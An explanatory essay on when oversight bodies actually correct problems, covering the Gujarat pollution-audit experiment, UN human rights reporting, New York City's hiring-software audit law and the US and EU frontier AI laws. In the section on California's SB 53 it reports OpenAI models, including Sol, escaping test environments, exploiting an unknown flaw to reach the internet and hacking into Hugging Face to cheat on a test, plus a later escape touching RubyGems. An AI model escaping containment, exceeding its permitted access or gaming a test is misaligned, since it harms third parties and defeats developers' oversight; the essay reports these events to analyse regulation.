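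The Justice Department's inspector general later did something close to a back-check. In 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which the court had approved. He then compared 25 other applications with the FBI files meant to support each factual statement. He found apparent errors or unsupported statements in every application, about 20 each on average. The department eventually judged only a few of the errors to be material, so most of the applications might have succeeded anyway. But the judges had no practical way to catch such errors, because they saw only the applications and not the files.

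Testing a reviewer with cases known to be bad avoids some of this uncertainty. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have learned this from the number of items screeners confiscated each day, because nobody knew how many they had missed. However, planted cases test only for the faults the testers think of, and staff who learn that a test is coming will do better than usual.

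### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat experiment took independent measurements and tried to repair the pollution audit system. Before it began, the audits had safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members and could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state pollution board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its auditor. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work, and one who had agreed the result in advance could save money by not taking the readings.

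Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change these incentives for 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
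| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or $800, so the new fee covered the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges carried out the back-checks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges had little reason to protect the auditors or the plants, because the rules barred them from auditing these plants. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the top rate and the least accurate quarter received the bottom rate, which kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees.

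#### Effects on the reports

Under the usual system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. The auditors' false readings had also tended to fall just below the limit, where a plant would look legal without looking suspiciously clean. For particulates, 73% of their reports on plants under the usual system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of plants were in that range in the back-checks. Under the new system the auditors' share fell to 39%, against 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

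Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The result therefore cannot be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. The firms' staff evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it paid.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. Auditors could have kept a higher fee or passed part of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors who were back-checked would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Two results hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution in plants under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. And when the researchers later back-checked some ordinary plants,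 auditors who had recently been through a back-check began to report more accurately in other ordinary plants, perhaps because they now thought they might be caught.

#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower in plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' earlier violations.

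The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and many of them stayed above the limit.

The board's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a much greater threat to a plant far over the limit than to one slightly over it. The experiment fixed the reporting, and plants' conduct improved where the board was already likely to act.

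Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and omit part of the cost of reducing it. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, because the colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors they check.

#### What happened when policy followed

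The Gujarat board approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one. The revised rules provided for random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among them. In 2018 India's national clean air programme encouraged other states to adopt the scheme, and US environmental regulators cited the experiment in their guidance on independent verification.

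All of this is good evidence that officials found the results convincing, but it does not show that the reformed audits are accurate. The old scheme also had sensible rules, and the researchers discovered how badly it worked only by measuring the pollution again. Testing the 2015 scheme in the same way would require a new round of back-checks by a body that neither the board nor the auditors control.

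### Why more inspections did little

The pollution board also sends its own inspectors to plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants raised compliance only slightly. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to go.

The regulator was already concentrating its visits on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Only extreme violators had much to fear from an inspection, and most of the additional random visits went to other plants.

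Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 plants are extreme violators, meaning they pollute badly enough for the regulator to punish them. A hundred random inspections will reach about five of them. If 15% of the plants that inspectors pick on suspicion are extreme violators, a hundred targeted inspections will reach 15. Duflo and colleagues estimated a similar ratio for pollution, with inspections that the regulator targeted reducing it about three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less secure than the finding that the additional visits did little.

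Random assignment helped in one Gujarat experiment because plants could no longer choose lenient auditors. In the other, it hampered inspections because the regulator could no longer use what it knew about which plants had problems. Discretion over where to inspect did more good than harm in this case, although reformers often distrust it because inspectors can use it to avoid a friend's factory. The regulator's information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

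An inspectorate needs both targeted and random inspections. Targeted inspections correct more violations, but they give a distorted picture of the industry because inspectors go where they expect trouble. A modest random sample shows how common violations are and whether the inspectors' suspicions are accurate. If random inspections find extreme violators as often as targeted ones do, the targeting isn't helping to find them.

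### Human rights reports nobody can enforce

The Gujarat board could impose penalties when it received accurate information, but United Nations human rights committees have no penalties to impose. A state that joins the Convention against Torture must report on its own conduct, normally every four years. A committee of ten independent experts reads the report, questions the government's delegation in public and publishes its conclusions. The committee can't compel a state to do anything, and many states report late or evasively, so the process looks like a clear case of ritual oversight.

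The political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons tested that impression in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). Using data on the reports states had submitted under the torture convention, they found that repeated reporting and review were associated with less pervasive torture. They attribute this to domestic politics. A review gives local organisations a date to prepare for and a chance to submit their own "shadow" reports, gives newspapers a story, and gives legislators questions to put to ministers. They found signs of all three effects. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they added that officials who prepare the reports may learn from doing so and come to accept some of the standards.

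If this is right, people inside the country supply the remedy the committee lacks, and repeated reporting matters because activists need several rounds to learn to use the procedure. But states are not randomly assigned to report. A government that is already reducing torture has less to hide and may report more willingly, and statistical controls can only partly remove that difference.

#### The case that the promises are empty

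In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui used data on government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that ratifying human rights treaties did not generally improve a state's conduct and sometimes went with worse conduct. They argued that governments ratify as window dressing, because joining is easy and nobody enforces the treaty, and that some may use the resulting legitimacy to deflect pressure. They also found that states with more links to international civil society treated people better. They called this combination a "paradox of empty promises", in which treaties do not directly improve conduct but help to legitimise the standards that activists use.

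Their second study, *Justice Lost!* (2007), is harder to reconcile with the idea that procedures become more effective over time. It found no improvement among the most repressive governments after ratification, even many years later. Local organisations cannot use a review to pressure a government that has imprisoned their members and closed the newspapers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the researchers measuring different things. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied ratification, which takes a signature and a vote, while Creamer and Simmons studied a review that governments have to go through repeatedly. Many states ratify but neglect the review.

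Their measures of abuse are also open to dispute. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department have become stricter and better informed. A government that tortures fewer people may get the same score as before because monitors now detect more abuse. When Fariss adjusted for this, states that had ratified the torture convention tended to behave better than others. He assumed that the standard for recording mass killings has changed less than the standard for rating abuse in general, which is plausible but hard to verify. Even after the adjustment, the worst governments do not count as successes. The evidence for repeated reporting is strongest where citizens have some freedom to use the reports.

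#### The Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet bloc allowed very little of that freedom, yet an unenforceable document still gained some force there. Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and almost every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on August 1, 1975. The Soviet leadership wanted the West to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. In return it agreed to passages on human rights, family reunification and the movement of people and information. The act was not legally binding and created no court or inspectorate. Many Western critics thought the Soviet Union had obtained something real in exchange for words.

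Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of violations and sent them to the governments that had signed. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. The founders of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia also appealed to the act. The signatories had also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, the first in Belgrade in 1977, where Western delegates could read out the names of prisoners to the governments holding them.

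The first results were terrible for the people involved. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still active and free, and they disbanded it. Anyone assessing the act that autumn would have had good reason to call its human rights provisions empty.

The meetings continued, and by the time the Vienna meeting closed in January 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev's government had released many political prisoners and accepted much more specific commitments on emigration, religion and monitoring. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the act helped bring this about by giving dissidents a standard their own government had signed and by tying better relations with the West to progress on human rights. But the Soviet economy was also failing, and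 Gorbachev wanted Western trade and arms agreements, so much of the change might have come without Helsinki.

The Korean armistice commission has kept meeting for much longer than the Helsinki process did, without a comparable recovery. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague could read the Helsinki text and pass information out, and Western governments had trade and credit to offer. Nobody in North Korea can do much with the commission's minutes. Continuing to meet seems to achieve little unless somebody can obtain and use what the meetings produce.

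### Rules that make a loss of power visible or costly

An oversight body that may one day recover has a reason to keep working, but its output can mislead people in the meantime. The easiest safeguard is disclosure. The US privacy board's staff must state on each report that no quorum approved it, and other bodies could state how many members they have, when they last had access and how many findings led to action. Disclosure protects attentive readers, but it puts little pressure on whoever caused the loss of members or access, and readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every report.

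A stronger rule lets an approval lapse if nobody renews it. When the European Commission decided in 2021 that personal data was safe in the United Kingdom, it limited the decisions to four years, so someone would have to review them even if no one complained. The deadline did force a review, but the Commission extended it by six months while the British parliament finished changing the law, and then renewed the decisions. The Commission's decision on the United States has periodic reviews but no expiry date, so it was not automatically affected when the privacy board lost its quorum. A clause ending the decision after, say, six months without a quorum would have given both governments a reason to fill the seats.

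It would also have punished thousands of companies for vacancies they did not cause. Officials are less likely to allow a lapse if it would do a lot of damage, and companies that expect an extension will not prepare for a lapse.

#### What happens when the overseer does nothing

Every approval system has a default outcome when the overseer fails to act, and changing that default can change who benefits from a weak overseer. Before 2016, an American manufacturer could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected, so an understaffed agency let chemicals through by not responding. Congress then reversed the default, and the EPA must now decide on a chemical's risk before production can begin.

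A new chemical is no longer approved by default when the EPA fails to act, but the manufacturer now has to wait. Reviews have often run well past 90 days, and manufacturers complain that this delays safer products as well as dangerous ones. The pressure has also shifted to the reviewers. In 2021 several EPA scientists alleged that managers had pressed them to play down the risks of new chemicals. So a lapse rule can lead an overseer that used to do nothing to approve too quickly instead.

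Under American law, if a licence holder applies for renewal in time, the old licence generally stays valid until the agency decides. The Indian Point nuclear plant near New York ran for several years on this basis after the original licence of one of its reactors expired in 2013. The rule is fair to an operator who has done everything required, but it also spares licence holders most of the consequences of delay.

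A state that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can block the ruling by appealing to a tribunal that has no members. This gives governments that expect to lose a reason to keep the seats empty. If the rules instead made a panel's ruling final when nobody could hear an appeal within a year, blocking appointments would no longer protect a losing government. But it would help a government that expected to win before panels and wanted to avoid an appeal, and a state with a sound legal objection would have nowhere to take it.

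#### Passing the remedy to someone else

Legislators can avoid this choice by transferring the power to act. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, needs four of its six members to make most decisions and lost its quorum in 2025. If it fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who complained may ask a court to declare the delay unlawful. If the court does so and the commission still doesn't act within 30 days, that person may sue the alleged violator. Similarly, federal employees whose appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board includes a claim of discrimination can take it to court if the board has not decided within 120 days.

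Such rules preserve a remedy without stopping anything that depends on the overseer, but they work only for people who know they have been wronged and can afford a lawyer. A dismissed clerk may not be able to spend years in court, as a campaign group may be able to do over a hidden donation.

An acting official can also keep an office running during a vacancy. When the head of GAO finished a 15-year term in December 2025, the chief operating officer became acting head, and she still held the post in November 2026. The office kept publishing, testifying and making recommendations. A lapse rule would have stopped that work over a vacancy that only the president and the Senate can fill. But because the work continued, neither had much reason to fill the post quickly, and an acting head who hopes for the permanent job may hesitate to offend the people who decide on it.

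## AI laws that require reports and audits

Several recent AI laws work mainly by making companies produce documents. An employer may have to publish an audit of its hiring software, or an AI developer may have to publish its safety rules and report serious accidents to the government. How well such a law can correct problems depends on who can examine the system itself, who reads the documents and what those readers can do in response. New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software in 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since checked the results.

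### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts people who have applied for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor typically calculates the share of candidates the tool selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each share by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American employers watch for ratios below 0.8, which federal regulators have long treated as a rough sign of possible discrimination.

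Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish a summary of the audit, including the rates, the ratios and the source of the data, and to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. But the law requires no action on the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws. The city keeps no list of approved auditors and only rules out those who work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool.

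#### Who decides whether the law applies

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. If two firms buy the same software, the law covers a firm that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, but not one that gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Nobody outside the firms can see the weights, and as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

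#### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents in October and November 2023, much as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
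|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor or holding back a finished audit. It may have emailed its notices to candidates, or put the documents where nobody can find them. Some of these explanations are lawful and some are not, but outsiders can't tell which one applies, so they can't count the employers that break the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". They also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

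The published audits were also very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began, and did not reply to the researchers.

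Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost far more. The federal employment regulator and applicants' lawyers could provide the remedy that Local Law 144 lacks, but the threat of such a case discourages employers from publishing the evidence for it.

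One company told the researchers that it uses these tools elsewhere but, because of the law, doesn't use them to hire for New York City jobs. This helps applicants only if the company's recruiters are fairer than its software, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

#### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

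The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. If a quarter of complaints get through and staff recognise 6% of the violations, then about 1.5% of the violations that people complain about are ever recognised:

0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015

That is only a rough guide, because a complaint that describes the fault makes the fault easier to recognise. The larger difficulty is that applicants seldom know software has scored them, let alone how much weight the score had. When *Null Compliance* came out, its researchers knew of no complaints.

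The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and write down its procedures. It also promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate". The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because officials would see how an employer uses its software instead of reading what it chose to publish. The city council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and a report on how such tools affect employees. More reporting is a common response to a failed audit, but this study could be useful if employers have to open their hiring data to the researchers.

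### Laws for frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. All three require large developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, which is the company's own rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. California came first with SB 53. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. New York's RAISE Act began as a different bill, but the governor and legislature agreed on an amendment that brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed with SB 315, the first of the three to require third-party audits (KPMG, *State AI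 Safety Laws*).

The European Union's AI Act had already placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models before August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

| Law | What the overseer can see | What the developer must report | Remedy | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published frameworks and model reports; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
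| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published frameworks and incident reports | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation | A new state oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027; audits from 2028) | Published frameworks; results of yearly independent audits | Safety incidents | Civil penalties | Private auditors and state officials |
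| EU AI Act (powers since August 2026) | Documents on request; access to the model for evaluation | Serious incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 |

The three state laws are comparable to the EU's in their definitions and duties, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that together they form a coherent regime comparable to the EU's. But the EU's remedies are much stronger. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while the largest California fine per violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The EU can also take a model off the market, while SB 53 doesn't even give officials the right to test one.

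SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks its own safety promises can be breaking the law. But the company writes its own framework, and a vague one is easy to follow. It may also change the framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

#### An incident outside the reporting rule

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them its flagship, Sol, broke out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers.

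California nevertheless concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could easily meet none of these conditions.

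The lack of a duty to report did little damage in this case, because OpenAI published an account and Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. A narrow definition matters more when the victim doesn't notice the attack and the developer prefers not to disclose it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

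Officials have used other powers to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had issued his office's own subpoena in August, although Alabama is not among the three states with a new frontier law. An attorney general can therefore demand evidence that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to send. However, officials can issue a subpoena only after the event, and only when they already know there is something to ask about.

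#### Europe's broader powers

The EU's reporting duty is broader, but OpenAI did not meet it after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a report required by the AI Act. The Commission could not yet impose fines in May. Its response to the missing report will be an early sign of whether the duty has any practical effect.

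The evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission then sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, so the unit had roughly one person per provider. The requests asked how companies secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said a related set of requests about training data was a necessary first step but not enough on its own to enforce the law.

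Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office's strongest powers reach models that a company is still testing. The Commission holds that developers must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Office can withdraw or recall a product, but an unreleased model is not yet on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin added that a provider can announce that it has shut down the offending model and carry on with another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

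Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but lacks political backing, money and expertise. He may be right about the resources even if Gori is right to doubt the law. More staff would help the Office find problems sooner, but probably only a contested case will settle whether it can order changes to a model that nobody outside the company can buy.

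### Permits and the Waymo order

California treats driverless cars differently from AI models. A company needs the state's permission to carry passengers without a driver, so officials can limit its service without first proving that anyone was harmed. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets.

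Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in either, which helped keep it below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the driving rules, the state could act even though nobody was hurt. Officials could also see the problem with the cars for themselves, because it happened on a public road in front of the highway patrol, but they have no such view of an AI model in a company's test environment.

A permit also gives a company a reason to be open with the regulator. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The state accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and the company soon halted driverless operations nationwide.

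These powers have a drawback that reporting rules avoid. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure isn't specific to freeways, but if it holds there, the order could increase injuries by returning passengers to cars with human drivers. A frontier AI permit would raise the same problem if it delayed a useful model. The timing of the permit would also matter, since a permit to release a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing.

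### Voluntary commitments

In 2023, before any of the frontier AI laws existed, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to promise, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

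A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised security, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. As with Local Law 144, outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or kept it without documentation. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than safety, although the companies had also promised some disclosure.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives voluntary promises somewhat more force, because a regulator with the power to request documents can now compare companies' conduct with what they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, committing themselves to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Pandit suggested that the AI Office check whether they are doing so.

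### Proxy compliance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of why a company might produce all the required signs of responsibility and still do too little about harm, which the paper calls proxy compliance. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a hospital. The vendor chooses how easy to make the system to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can punish harm only if somebody has produced evidence of it.

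Buyers will not accept a system below a minimum level of auditability. The vendor provides only that minimum, because more auditability would cost money and make a penalty more likely. The vendor also reduces harm only until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. Buyers could make up for this by monitoring the system themselves, but a buyer that cannot afford to switch vendors, such as a hospital, has little use for evidence of harm, so it monitors less.

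In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and it would be worth society's while to remove the whole risk. The vendor's spending on safety removes an amount *e* from that chance:

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *A*, up to a maximum of 0.6

Here 0.2 is the required level of auditability, *m* is the customer's monitoring and *A* is the pressure from independent audits that the vendor doesn't control. The formula divides by (1 + *m*) because the vendor also benefits when its customer monitors less, which happens as the system becomes safer. With no monitoring and no audits, *e* is only about 0.18.

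| Setting | Monitoring (*m*) | Risk removed (*e*) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The vendor meets the same auditability requirement in all three settings. An official who checked only for compliance could not distinguish a setting with a 37% chance of harm from one with none.

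The perfect result in the last row depends on the audit pressure Burnat and Davidson chose, *A* = 1, though by their formula about 0.42 would have been enough. Raising the required minimum from 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale that ends at 1, would also remove the whole risk without independent audits, provided the vendor still finds it worthwhile to sell. The model is therefore a stronger argument against weak disclosure rules than against disclosure itself. The value of disclosure depends on whether the information would let somebody prove that harm occurred.

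In the model, a duty to report incidents helps only to the extent that usable reports reach the regulator and lead to action. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so its reporting rule added nothing in that case. Making companies pay directly for harm would improve their incentives even where evidence about their internal practices is poor, though someone would still have to establish that the harm occurred and who caused it.

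Burnat and Davidson did not fit their model to data, and it has a single vendor with no rivals and no reputation to protect. A company that fears losing customers after a public accident may do more than the model predicts. They regard the White House study as consistent with their account. The missing audits in New York are also consistent with it, but simple ignorance of the law could explain them too. A stronger test would be to give independent auditors access to only some vendors' systems and check whether the gap between the vendors' claims and the measured results narrows.

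### Could more rules reduce control?

In proxy compliance, the required documents achieve too little. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that more regulation can even reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. In response to new rules, it divides responsibility among its compliance, legal, data and technology teams until nobody clearly has the authority to switch the system off, which Frimpong calls "fragmentation of authority". It sets up an ethics committee that has no veto ("symbolic governance expansion"). It buys the system from an outside vendor, so it is responsible for decisions made by software it can neither inspect nor change ("externalisation of control"). Eventually, a manager who sees a fault needs so many approvals that the bank reacts too late ("authority paralysis").

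Each is plausible, and the first two have long histories in research on organisations. But Frimpong presents the hypothesis as a conceptual framework and tests none of it. Regulation may not be the cause. Banks buy software from outside vendors because it is cheaper than writing their own, and would do so without any AI law. Large firms with complicated systems also tend to have both more rules and less control, so a simple comparison of firms would make regulation look harmful even if it had no effect.

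The time a firm takes to stop a faulty system would be a fairer measure. Researchers could plant a harmless fault in the lending software of several banks before and after a new law takes effect, and do the same at similar banks not covered by the law. If only the regulated banks became slower, Frimpong would have a strong case. The result might also depend on what the law required, since a rule that one named person must be able to shut the system down adds a procedure but concentrates authority instead of dividing it.

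### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of the state laws accept that disclosure does not correct much on its own, but defend it as the best way to begin when nobody yet knows which rules would work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), explains that if lawmakers act early, they may lock in bad rules for a technology that changes within months, and if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence lawmakers will need to write better rules.

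AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's hiring law supports part of this argument. Its detailed definition of a covered tool let employers avoid the law, while the documents it required to be published let students and state auditors discover how badly it was working.

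The same history shows the risk of requiring disclosure without verifying it. New York had more than two years of disclosure before the Comptroller reported that hardly anyone was checking it. California's law has the same gap for now, since no official has the right to examine a model and the reporting threshold missed the most prominent incident of the law's first year. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so the state has at least begun to hire people who can understand them.

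Existing state laws may not last long enough for a disclosure-first strategy to work. KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them, and it is unclear how much a provision letting companies follow federal rules instead would reduce that risk. The strategy is good only if a second step follows disclosure, and a federal law that froze the rules at disclosure would prevent that step.

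### How much an audit can assure

Illinois's audits come closest to a second step in American law, but "independent audit" can mean anything from reading a company's documents to inspecting its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that people who rely on an audit know how much it could have found.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
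|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; speaks mainly to the properties of particular systems | Best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
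| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

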